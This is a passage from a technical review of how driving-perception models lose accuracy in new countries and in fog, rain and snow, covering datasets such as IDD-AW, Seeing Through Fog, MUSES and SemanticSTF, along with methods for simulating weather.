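Segmentation doesn't use 3D boxes, so a wrong guess about the hidden end of a car can't lower the score, but segmentation models still do much worse abroad. In *No More Discrimination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on Cityscapes and tested it in four cities. They picked random locations in Google Street View and downloaded 1,600 pairs of images per city, each pair showing the same place at two times. Annotators labelled 100 images per city for testing, using 13 of the Cityscapes classes.

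| City | Trained on Cityscapes | Adapted without labels | Fine-tuned with local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 64.6 | | |
| Rome | 38.2 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Rio | 38.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| Tokyo | 39.2 | 42.8 | 48.3 |
| Taipei | 35.1 | 39.6 | 46.4 |

Tokyo has the highest score of the four cities in Chen and colleagues' results, and Rome, the closest to Frankfurt, has the second lowest. These scores don't support their conclusion that the loss grows with distance from Frankfurt. The 26-point drop in Rome suggests that much of the loss comes from the switch to Street View images. The Frankfurt images come from Cityscapes, so they were taken with the same camera and labelled by the same rules as the training data.

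There are no per-class scores for Frankfurt, so the drop for each class can't be calculated. The lowest scores abroad are for small objects and two-wheelers. IoU is 0.1 to 8.7% for traffic lights, 3.7 to 10.7% for traffic signs and 1.6 to 15.3% for motorcycles. Bicycles score 0.6 to 5.2% except in Tokyo, where they score 33.8%.

Fine-tuning with local labels helps separate unfamiliar objects from objects that are hard for this network in any city. Traffic lights in Rome and Rio score 0.0% even after fine-tuning, so the change of city is probably not the main problem. In Taipei, where scooters are far more common than in Frankfurt, fine-tuning raises the IoU for motorcycles from 15.3% to 47.8%.

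The adaptation method uses adversarial training, first on whole images and then class by class. It also uses the image pairs. If a patch looks the same in both images, it probably shows something that doesn't move, so the method rules out classes such as car and person. For example, if the network gives a patch a 50% probability of being a car, 30% of being a building and 20% of being road, ruling out car raises the probability of building to 60% and of road to 40%.

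The full method adds 3.6 to 4.7 points, which closes 84% of the gap to the locally trained model in Rome but only about 40% in the other cities. The Rome figure makes the method look better than it is, because the locally trained model is weak. That model learned from only 90 images, and its IoU for buses fell from 30.4% to 10.6%. Adaptation also made the model worse at labelling sky in every city except Taipei, much as adversarial training did on Dark Zurich.

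### Indian roads in bad weather

*IDD-AW* differs from the usual training data in both country and weather. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2023) selected 1,500 images taken in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in low light and 1,000 in snow, from 202 drives through cities, countryside and hills in India. A prism in the camera splits the light, so the colour and near-infrared images show the same moment. All images from a given drive go into the same set, either training or test.

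The labels in IIIT Hyderabad's India Driving Dataset form a tree with four levels, from 7 broad groups down to 30 classes. They include autorickshaws, animals and billboards, which are not covered by the 19 classes used for scoring in Cityscapes. There is also a label for areas beside the road where a car could probably drive safely.

Shaik and colleagues trained InternImage, a large convolutional network, on several datasets. IDD is an older set of more than 10,000 images from Indian roads in clear weather, with the same 30 classes. These are the mIoU scores on the IDD-AW test images:

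| Trained on | Rain | Fog | Low light | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 46 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 46 |
| ACDC | 47 | 51 | 42 | 38 | 48 |
| IDD | 52 | 55 | 50 | 33 | 54 |
| IDD-AW | 62 | 64 | 62 | 53 | 64 |
| IDD-AW with near-infrared | 66 | 65 | 63 | 53 | 67 |

A model trained on clear-weather images from India (IDD) scored 54, while one trained on bad-weather images from Switzerland (ACDC) scored 48. This suggests that place matters more than weather, but IDD is also much larger than ACDC. The comparison is also rough because the Cityscapes and ACDC models seem to have been scored on fewer classes.

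Snow is the exception. The IDD model does worst of all there, and models trained only on IDD-AW's rain, fog or low-light images score 29 or 30, whereas in ACDC a model trained on rain scored 63.5 in snow. The likely reason is that India's snow falls in the mountains, where the roads and traffic are different, so the snow images differ from the others in place as well as weather. The snow results include no scores for autorickshaws, sidewalks or traffic lights, presumably because the test images show none.

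#### A score weighted by the severity of mistakes

Ordinary mIoU treats all wrong labels alike, although mistaking a truck for a bus is less dangerous than mistaking a pedestrian for road. Shaik and colleagues therefore propose Safe mIoU, which subtracts a penalty based on how far apart two classes are in the label tree. For an important class c, the score is

safe IoU = IoU − sum over wrong classes s of (d / 4) × (pixels of c labelled as s) / (TP + FP + FN)

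Here d is half the number of steps between the two classes in the tree, and 4 is the number of levels. For example, d is 1 for truck and bus, and 3 for motorcycle and sidewalk. The important classes are traffic participants and roadside objects. Other classes get a penalty only for pixels that the model labels as an important class. Safe mIoU is the average over all classes.

Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 truck pixels correctly and the other 30 as bus, with no false positives. Its IoU for trucks is 70%, and its safe IoU is 70 − 30/4 = 62.5%. If it labels 70 of 100 motorcycle pixels correctly and the other 30 as sidewalk, again with no false positives, the IoU is still 70%, but the safe IoU is 70 − 3 × 30/4 = 47.5%.

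The model trained on all of IDD-AW has an mIoU of 64% and a Safe mIoU of 51%. For a model trained and tested on snow, the figures are 53% and 28%. Safe mIoU can never be higher than mIoU, so a drop alone doesn't reveal a safety problem, and comparing the drops for different classes is more useful. The score for cars falls 4 points, from 85 to 81%, while the score for people in rain falls 33, from 48 to 15%. A penalty that large requires an average tree distance of at least 2.5 between the true and predicted classes, so the model mostly confused these people with very different classes. Tree distance is only a rough measure of danger, since it doesn't depend on whether the person is in front of the car or far off to the side.

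### Why models lose accuracy abroad

The evidence is strongest for object size, because Wang and colleagues changed only the dimensions of the boxes and recovered most of the accuracy lost between KITTI and Waymo. How much a size error matters depends on the scoring rule. If the predicted box for a 5.3-metre pickup is correct at the near end but 1.7 metres too short, its centre is off by 0.85 metres. Under the nuScenes rule, that still counts as a hit at all but the strictest of the four distance limits.

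Unfamiliar vehicles are a more serious problem, because a model has no correct label for a class it never learned. The model trained on IDD-AW has an IoU of 83% on autorickshaws, so they are not especially hard to recognise, but a model trained on Cityscapes can only assign them to another class.

These studies provide less evidence about road layout. Even a model trained with Indian labels does poorly at the edges of the road, with an IoU of 51% for drivable ground beside the road and 48% for sidewalks, compared with 95% for the road itself. The map-drawing tests between Boston and Singapore are better evidence, because the sensors were identical.

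Labelling rules can lower a model's score even when its detections are correct. Yang and colleagues found that Lyft's annotators left many cars at the sides of the road unlabelled. A detector trained on Waymo finds these cars, but they count as false positives.

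## Lidar, radar and cameras in real fog, rain and snow

Datasets from different countries often use different sensors, but bad weather changes what even the same sensors record. In dense fog, a lidar may detect nothing beyond 25 metres, while a radar works almost as usual. ACDC has only camera images, so researchers need other datasets to compare how the sensors fail and to test whether one can make up for another.

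### What weather does to each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light. Part of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight adds a grey veil to the image. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%. If visibility is V, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is about

e^(−3d/V)

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, on the way to the car and on the way back, so the share of its light that remains is about e^(−6d/V). With a visibility of 50 metres, the formulas give these values:

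| Distance | Camera contrast | Lidar echo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

This assumes that fog weakens the lidar's infrared light about as much as visible light. The values fit the measurements in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019). The lidars tested there had ranges of 100 and 120 metres in clear air, but only about 25 metres in a fog chamber with visibility below 50 metres.

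Fog in the first few metres in front of the car also reflects part of the pulse. A standard lidar reports only one or two echoes per pulse, so if the fog's echo is stronger than the echo from another car, the scan may have a point in mid-air and none on that car. The weaker echo can still be present in the raw signal. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), which presents a dataset of complete lidar signals, standard processing discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog. Better processing might therefore recover some of the lost objects, but the dataset does not yet include natural fog or detection results.

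*3D Semantic Segmentation in the Wild* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes how snowflakes add false points to a lidar scan, while settled snow hides the type of ground and changes the shape of objects. Rainwater on the road can reflect the laser like a mirror, which also produces false points.

Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long at the usual frequency of 77 gigahertz, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, so fog hardly scatters them. Radar's main weakness is its low resolution. The radar Bijelic and colleagues used has an angular resolution of 1 degree, which is 1.7 metres at 100 metres, or about the width of a car. It does not measure height and reports at most 100 targets at a time.

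### Finding enough fog to test on

Bijelic and colleagues cite estimates that thick fog occurs during only 0.01% of typical driving in North America, and that even in foggy regions visibility drops below 50 metres at most 15 times a year. They drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019, in a car with a stereo camera, two lidars, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera. A gated camera sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter after a short delay, when the light reflected by nearby fog has passed.

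Annotators labelled every hundredth frame with 2D and 3D boxes. The labelled set has about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 kilometre) and 1,000 in dense fog (below 100 metres). Bijelic and colleagues trained only on clear-weather frames, recorded by day and night, because they considered bad weather too rare to supply enough training data. Training and test recordings come from different places.

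They also labelled 1,500 frames from the fog chamber, at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 metres. A chamber lets researchers record the same scene with and without fog, which is nearly impossible on a road. Later chamber datasets by the same group and its partners are for testing distance estimates instead of object detection. Princeton University's *Adverse Weather Driving Datasets* page lists one with 17 levels of fog, with visibility from 20 to 100 metres, and a newer one with measured distances of up to 200 metres.

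### Detection with one sensor or four

The detectors in this comparison find cars in the camera image, so the lidar and radar data has to be projected onto it. The scores are AP at KITTI's middle level of difficulty:

| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
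| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All four, combined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All four, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, combined throughout | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Same, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Lidar loses more than half of its AP in dense fog, while the camera detector scores slightly higher than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues attribute such increases to simpler scenes, with fewer cars hiding one another. Radar's AP also rises, from 8.5 to 13.6, which supports this explanation because fog should barely affect radar. The foggy scenes were presumably easier for the camera and lidar too, so fog itself probably lowers their scores by more than the table shows. Annotators may also have missed distant cars in the fog, as on ACDC.

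The task favours the camera because the detector only has to draw a rectangle in the image, so lidar's main strength, measuring distance, doesn't count. Lidar would probably do better relative to the camera in a 3D test.

Adding sensors can also make a detector worse. In dense fog, the two simple ways of combining all four sensors score 9 to 10 points below the camera alone. These detectors were trained only in clear weather, where a car that appears in the image nearly always appears in the lidar scan too, so they could not learn that this fails in fog. AVOD, an existing detector that combines camera and lidar, falls from 58.7 to 26.3.

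### Weighting sensors by the information they carry

To limit the damage from a failing sensor, Bijelic and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how varied the values in a signal are. For each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, it is

H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with the value i, from 0 to 255. If all pixels have the same value, as in a patch without any lidar returns, the entropy is 0 bits. If half of them have one value and half another, it is 1 bit. The maximum is 8 bits. The method then works as follows:

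1. It projects the data from every sensor onto the camera image. Each lidar point carries its distance, height and echo strength, and pixels without a measurement are zero.
2. It calculates the entropy of each sensor's data in every part of the image.
3. A small network turns the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensors' features by them.
4. The four parts of the detector exchange these weighted features at several stages.

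During training, the researchers randomly switch off sensors and set their entropy to zero. The detector therefore learns to work when a sensor provides no information, even though it never trains on fog.

A measurement can have high entropy and still be wrong. For example, snowflakes can fill a patch of a lidar scan with false points at many different distances, which gives it high entropy. The weights also add more in clear weather (5.3 points) than in dense fog (4.2 points), so their benefit isn't specific to bad weather.

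Bijelic and colleagues emphasise that their method beats other ways of combining sensors by almost 10 points in dense fog. But its lead over the camera alone in dense fog is only 3.2 points, compared with 9.8 in clear weather and 9.3 in snow or rain. The method largely prevents the lidar's failure from ruining the result, but the other sensors can't add much in such fog. Two methods of adapting the camera detector to bad weather didn't help either, scoring 78.1 and 77.0 in dense fog, compared with 78.3 without adaptation.

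### MUSES and objects that are hard to tell apart

Seeing Through Fog has boxes around objects but no labels for road, sidewalk or other surfaces. MUSES has panoptic labels, which cover both objects and surfaces. Brödermann and colleagues recorded it in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023 with a camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera. An event camera reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, so it reacts quickly and can capture very bright and very dark areas in the same scene.

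Of the 2,500 labelled images in MUSES, 500 show clear days and 1,000 show fog, rain or snow by day. The other 1,000 were taken at night, with 250 each in clear weather, fog, rain and snow. Researchers can therefore use it to test combinations such as snow at night. Training, validation and test images come from separate places.

Annotators labelled the camera images in two passes, as for ACDC, but in the second pass they could also look at the lidar and event data. This produced about 1.5 times as many labelled objects as the first pass. The annotators also marked pixels whose class was unclear, which make up about a quarter of all pixels, and pixels whose class was clear but not which object they belonged to, as at the blurred border between two parked cars.

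The lidar alone would have been a poor basis for labels, because in fog 43% of the labelled objects have fewer than ten lidar points and 22% have none.

The main score for MUSES is panoptic quality (PQ). A predicted object counts as found if its IoU with a real object is above 0.5. For each class,

PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all found objects) / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

TP, FP and FN count whole objects here, not pixels. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians. A model finds three of them with an IoU of 80% each, misses one and reports one that doesn't exist. Its PQ is 2.4 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 60%. Surfaces such as road each count as one object per image.

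Brödermann and colleagues trained the same type of network, Mask2Former, on different sets of sensors. The scores are PQ, and each weather column includes both day and night:

| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
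| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 44.8 | 51.3 |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 54.1 | 49.7 | 53.6 |

Adding lidar, radar and an event camera helps most at night, by 10.3 points, and least in fog, by 3.8. Lidar is the most useful of the three in every condition, but in fog its lead over radar shrinks to 0.4 points. This fits the results from Seeing Through Fog, even though the tasks, networks and lidars differ. The event camera adds about 3 points in most conditions but almost nothing in snow, perhaps because falling flakes change the brightness all over the image.

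The glass in front of the cameras and lidar had a water-repellent coating, and the team wiped it regularly. On a car that nobody cleans, all of these sensors except the radar would probably do worse.

MUSES also has a test for models that can mark classes and objects as uncertain. As on ACDC, using the model's own confidence lowers the average score from 46.9 to 44.3, while using the annotators' uncertainty labels raises it to 75.2. The test used none of the extra sensors, so it doesn't show whether they help a model detect its own mistakes.

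### Which failures extra sensors remove

*DGFusion* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sensor's reliability depends on distance as well as weather. In fog, for example, lidar is still accurate at short range, while radar also works at long range. The model learns to estimate the distance to each part of the image and combines the sensors there accordingly. Lidar supplies the correct distances for training, except for the 20% of points that differ most from the model's own estimates, which are excluded because many of them are false returns.

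OneFormer is a camera model with the same type of image network, so it gives a fair idea of what the extra sensors add:

| Model | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer, camera only | 58.3 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 55.2 |
| DGFusion, four sensors | 62.2 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |

Extra sensors shrink the gap between day and night from 9.7 points to 2.0, so darkness is the problem they come closest to solving. The gap between clear weather and rain also nearly disappears. In fog, the extra sensors now add 5.2 points, but the score is still the lowest of the four weather conditions.

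Adding only a lidar to the camera gives most of this gain. DGFusion scores 60.2 with those two sensors, and radar and the event camera together add another 0.8 points. The choice of network matters about as much as the sensors, since OneFormer with only a camera beats the Mask2Former model with all four sensors.

DGFusion still misses or poorly outlines many objects. Its panoptic quality (PQ) is 69.3 for surfaces and other background but only 49.7 for objects such as cars and people. In one daytime snow scene, it finds one of two pedestrians on a sidewalk, while the camera-only and older fusion models shown for comparison find neither. It processes fewer than 7 images per second on a powerful graphics card, while the camera records 30.

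In the worst weather, the camera may be useless. K-Radar is a dataset with camera, lidar and a radar that also measures height. *RAF* (2026), a paper on combining these sensors, groups K-Radar's 58 recordings by what the camera shows instead of by type of weather. In 9 of them, snow, rain or fog obscures the whole image and no objects are visible. A car in those conditions would depend on radar and whatever the lidar still detects. In *FogDrive* (2026), a computer-generated dataset, adding radar improves detection at every fog density, but the simulation leaves out any effect of fog on radar.

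### Labelling lidar points in bad weather

Xiao and colleagues created SemanticSTF by labelling every point in 2,076 lidar scans from Seeing Through Fog. They chose 694 scans with snow, 637 with dense fog, 631 with light fog and all 114 with rain. Annotators used the camera images and Google Street View to identify unclear points, and spent an average of 4.3 hours on each scan of a busy city centre.

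The usual test is to train a network on SemanticKITTI, a German dataset recorded in normal weather, and score it on the 250 validation scans of SemanticSTF. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, report the best results so far with a method called A3Point. The scores are mIoU:

| Training | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All |
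|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI, Xiao | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| SemanticKITTI, Li | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 31.4 |
| SemanticKITTI with A3Point | 41.1 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| SemanticSTF labels | 51.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 54.7 |

Li and colleagues' unadapted network scores 62.7 on SemanticKITTI and 31.4 on SemanticSTF. Results in light fog suggest that much of this drop has a cause other than the weather. Xiao and colleagues write that scans in light fog resemble those in normal weather, but their unadapted model scores no better there than in dense fog. This is partly because the dense-fog validation scans contain no bicycles or motorcycles, while in light fog both classes count towards the score and the model gets zero on them. Without these two classes, its light-fog score is 29.1, almost the same as its 29.5 in dense fog.

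If dense fog were the main problem, the model should do much better in light fog. The roads, lidar mounting and annotators also differ between the two datasets, and these differences probably explain a large part of the loss. SemanticSTF has no clear-weather scans, so researchers can't measure how large that part is.

Snow has a visible effect of its own. In Xiao and colleagues' per-class results, the unadapted model's IoU on road is 42% in snow and 69 to 72% in the other three conditions. Its IoU on buildings is highest in snow, at 72%, which is consistent with snow on the ground causing the low road score. The rain scores are less reliable because the validation set has only about 14 rain scans.

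A3Point trains a network on clear-weather scans after deleting 20 to 80% of the points and shifting the rest by a few centimetres. This alone raises the mIoU from 31.4 to 38.7. Heavy changes can make the labels wrong, because a car that has lost most of its points may look like a bush. The method therefore learns which mistakes the network usually makes on unchanged scans. Where the network's predictions on a changed scan don't fit any of the usual patterns for the labelled class, the method stops training on the original label. This raises the mIoU by another 2.6 percentage points.

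A3Point closes 42% of the gap between Li and colleagues' unadapted model and the fully supervised one. But that figure includes motorcycles and motorcyclists, which are very rare in SemanticSTF. A3Point scores 57.5% on motorcycles and 46.4% on motorcyclists, while the fully supervised model scores 0.0% on both. Without these two classes, A3Point closes only 26% of the gap.

Networks can learn to recognise much of the clutter from labelled examples. In SemanticSTF, Xiao and colleagues created a separate class for points that nobody could identify because of the weather, such as those from thick snow cover. Five networks trained on the dataset reached an IoU of 57 to 68% on this class.

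### Spray from the vehicle in front

On a wet road, a vehicle can throw up a cloud of water even after the rain has stopped. The cloud's size depends on the vehicle's speed and type, so ordinary recordings rarely allow a systematic test. In *SemanticSpray++*, Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2024) labelled 36 scenes from an empty airstrip. In these scenes, a car with a camera, lidar and radar followed 20 to 30 metres behind a small car or a large van at 50 to 130 km/h.

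As speed rises, the lidar records fewer points on the vehicle in front. Spray also adds false points, which detectors can mistake for objects. In camera images, spray blurs the vehicle, wipers cover it and sunlight on the wet road overexposes parts of the picture.

Piroli and colleagues tested three lidar detectors trained on nuScenes. They then fine-tuned them on scans from the airstrip without any spray and tested them again. The scores are mAP over the car and the van, with an IoU threshold of 0.5:

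| Detector | nuScenes only | Fine-tuned without spray |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 37.2 | 81.9 |
| SECOND | 52.8 | 79.2 |
| CenterPoint | 21.9 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning on scans without spray raised the scores by 26 to 58 points, so most of the original loss must have come from differences other than spray, such as the position of the lidar and the class labels. Before fine-tuning, SECOND had an AP of 96.1 on the car but 9.5 on the van. nuScenes has no van class, so Piroli and colleagues counted a detection of the van as correct if it was labelled a truck, bus, trailer or construction vehicle, but not if it was labelled a car.

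Spray still caused false detections after fine-tuning, even though the detectors had trained on the same airstrip with the same two vehicles, always straight ahead. The scores therefore don't show that spray is harmless. Without a test score in dry conditions for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the water.

Some camera failures are brief enough for software to compensate for them. YOLOv8m, a 2D detector, had an mAP of 74.4, which rose to 79.5 when a tracking program linked its detections over time. SemanticSpray++ also has labels for the radar data, but Piroli and colleagues didn't test a radar detector, so it is still unclear how much radar would help behind a truck on a wet motorway.

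### Rain and a new city at the same time

Waymo's recordings from Kirkland, a suburb of Seattle, are mostly rainy. Waymo's main training data comes mostly from dry weather in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. If a detector trained on the main data does worse in Kirkland, the cause could be the rain, the city or both.

Testing a detector on dry days in Kirkland would separate the effect of the rain from the effect of the city. If its AP were 60 in dry San Francisco, 55 in dry Kirkland and 45 in rainy Kirkland, about 5 points of the loss would come from the city and 10 from the rain. Training a fully supervised model on the Kirkland data wouldn't separate the two effects, because the model would learn about both from the same labels.

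## How weather is simulated and what simulated tests have shown

Adding fog to a clear photo leaves the place, traffic, camera and labels unchanged, so any change in a model's score comes from the fog. Researchers can lay a generic effect over the photo, calculate the effect from the distance to the object at each pixel, or render the whole scene in a simulator. These methods differ a lot in what they include, so the meaning of a low score depends on the method.

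### Generic image corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard set of generic effects, usually called Common Corruptions, to test networks that name the main object in a photo. Its 15 corruptions, each applied at five severities, are three types of noise, four types of blur, four weather effects and four digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression.

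YAMLE, a software package, includes an adapted copy of the code. The four weather effects work like this:

- Snow: the program generates random noise, keeps only the brightest specks and smears them into roughly vertical streaks. It then whitens the photo and adds the streaks.
- Frost: it picks a photo of frost, cuts out a random section and mixes it with the image. At severity 3, both go into the mix at 70% strength.
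- Fog: it adds a random cloud pattern and scales the brightness back down.
- Brightness: it makes every pixel lighter, by 10 to 50% of the full range.

None of these effects uses information about the scene, so snow falls in front of the street but never settles on it. None of them imitates night either, although one adds a kind of noise that dark photos often contain. The brightness effect only makes images lighter.

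Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a model that has learned these particular effects would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for comparing versions of a model before the final test.

### Fog that depends on distance

In real fog, a distant car fades more than a near one. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, reproduce this with a standard formula for daytime fog:

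observed colour = scene colour × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

The share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, t, depends on the distance d in metres and the density of the fog, β. Airlight is the colour of the fog. Visibility is about 3/β metres and is below 1 kilometre in fog, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

Suppose β is 0.02, which gives a visibility of 150 metres. On a scale from 0 to 255, a dark car has a brightness of 50, the road next to it 100 and the airlight 200.

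| | t | Car | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 50.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 m away | 67.0% | 99.5 | 133.0 | 33.5 |
| 100 m away | 13.5% | 179.7 | 186.5 | 6.8 |

At 20 metres the car still stands out clearly. At 100 metres it has nearly vanished.

The generic fog corruption does not vary with distance. At severity 3, it would reduce the difference between car and road to about 14 whether the car is 5 or 100 metres away, assuming that the photo contains some pure white and that the cloud pattern is equally thick over the car and the road. The formula gives a difference of about 14 at about 63 metres, so compared with real fog of this density, the corruption obscures closer objects too much and more distant ones too little.

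To apply the formula, Sakaridis and colleagues needed the distance to every pixel. Cityscapes has a stereo camera, but its distance maps contain large gaps and errors. They repaired the maps and added the fog as follows:

1. They compared the left and right images and discarded distances for which the colours didn't match.
2. They divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treated each patch as a flat surface.
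3. Where a patch had too few reliable distances, they copied the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour.
4. They calculated t for every pixel and smoothed it without blurring the outlines of objects.
5. They estimated the airlight from the image and applied the formula.

Foggy Cityscapes simulates fog at five densities, with visibility ranging from about 600 metres down to 50. All of its fine labels come from the original clear images, so they required no extra annotation.

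Fog added to sunny photos can look unconvincing because the photos keep their sharp shadows and strong contrast, which real fog would remove. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected a refined set of 550 from the 3,475 finely labelled training and validation images, all with an overcast sky and an airlight estimate taken from a patch of sky. Errors in the distances also leave visible flaws, as *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out. That project avoids these flaws by adding fog to Synscapes, a set of computer-generated streets with exact distances, but the streets are then artificial too.

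The formula also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the airlight is the same throughout the image. The assumption about airlight generally holds only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, so this method is unsuitable for foggy nights.

### Detectors on corrupted and foggy images

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes and to two sets of everyday photos, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They named the results Cityscapes-C, PASCAL-C and COCO-C. The corrupted score is the average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Faster R-CNN, a widely used 2D detector, had trained only on the original images of each dataset:

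| Dataset | Original images | Corrupted images | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The detector loses two thirds of its score on street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a reason. The scoring rule may explain part of the difference from PASCAL VOC, where a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. The other two scores average over thresholds up to 0.95, so a slightly misplaced box lowers them more.

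The 12.2 covers more than bad weather, since 11 of the 15 corruptions are noise, blur or digital effects, some of which greatly reduce performance. On PASCAL VOC, impulse noise lowers the score drastically even though it changes only a few pixels. Fog changes nearly the whole image but lowers the score less, because edges and other local details remain.

A better network scores higher on corrupted images, but it loses about as many points to the corruption. On COCO, replacing the part of Faster R-CNN that extracts image features with a much larger one raised the score from 36.3 to 41.3 on original images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on corrupted ones, so the gap stayed at about 18 points.

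Michaelis and colleagues also found a cheap way to make detectors more robust. They restyled the training images to look like randomly chosen paintings, which keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures. They tested the detectors on Foggy Cityscapes as well:

| Training images | Original Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | Fog, 600 m | Fog, 300 m | Fog, 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
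| Restyled | 28.5 | 14.7 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

Training on both sets recovers 21% of the performance lost on Cityscapes-C and 42% of that lost in the densest fog, while barely reducing performance on clear images. The detector never trained on fog. It probably improved because it learned to rely more on shape, and fog tends to wash out texture before it hides an outline.

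In simulated fog with a visibility of 150 metres, the detector loses almost half its score without restyling, whereas detectors lost little or nothing in ACDC's real fog. One possible reason is that a car completely hidden by simulated fog keeps its box from the clear image and counts as missed, while a car hidden by real fog may have no label. The score without fog is also the same as for ordinary Cityscapes, so Michaelis and colleagues seem to have used the whole validation set, including the sunny scenes that Sakaridis and colleagues considered unsuitable for adding fog.

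More recent models still have trouble with the generic corruptions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and finds that scores on ordinary images have improved faster than scores on corrupted ones. Segmentation models built on transformers hold up clearly better than convolutional ones. The main measure is a model's score on whichever corruption hurts it most, and the main results are for general photos, so they relate only loosely to weather on the road. The measure also depends on the chosen severity. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025), Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues compare scores on Cityscapes-C with scores on ACDC. They use severity 3 because they consider severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

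### Rendering rain

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because each nearby drop leaves its own streak and bends light like a small lens. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, start from a clear photo, the distance to each pixel and a rainfall rate R in millimetres per hour. Their method has five steps:

1. Most drops are too small or too far away to fill a pixel. The program treats them as thin fog, which lets through a share of exp(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d) of the light, with d in kilometres.
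2. A physical simulation calculates the paths of drops at least 1 millimetre wide, taking into account the camera settings and the speed of the car.
3. For each drop, the program takes the best match from a database of real streak shapes and stretches it to fit the path.
4. It estimates the colour of the streak. A drop gathers light from a field of 165 degrees, much wider than the photo, so the program has to guess the surroundings from the photo.
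5. It blurs streaks that are out of focus, blends them into the image and restores the original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

In rain falling at 100 millimetres per hour, the formula in the first step leaves 51% of the light from an object 100 metres away, compared with 14% in fog with a visibility of 150 metres. Even very heavy rain therefore hides distant objects less than moderately dense fog does, and much of the damage in this simulation probably comes from the streaks.

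Halder and colleagues tested six detectors on KITTI and six segmentation networks on Cityscapes, with simulated rain at seven rates and fog at seven densities. In rain of 200 millimetres per hour, the detectors' mAP fell by 12 to 30% in relative terms. The segmentation networks did much worse, losing at least 30% in heavy fog and almost 60% in strong rain. ESPNet was among the top three segmentation networks in clear weather but lost 85% in the heaviest rain and came last.

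These are losses in extreme weather. The paper's introduction calls 100 millimetres per hour "a typical autumn shower", but the paper later puts moderate rain at about 10 and heavy rain at more than 50. Outside the tropics, rain of 200 millimetres per hour usually lasts only a few minutes.

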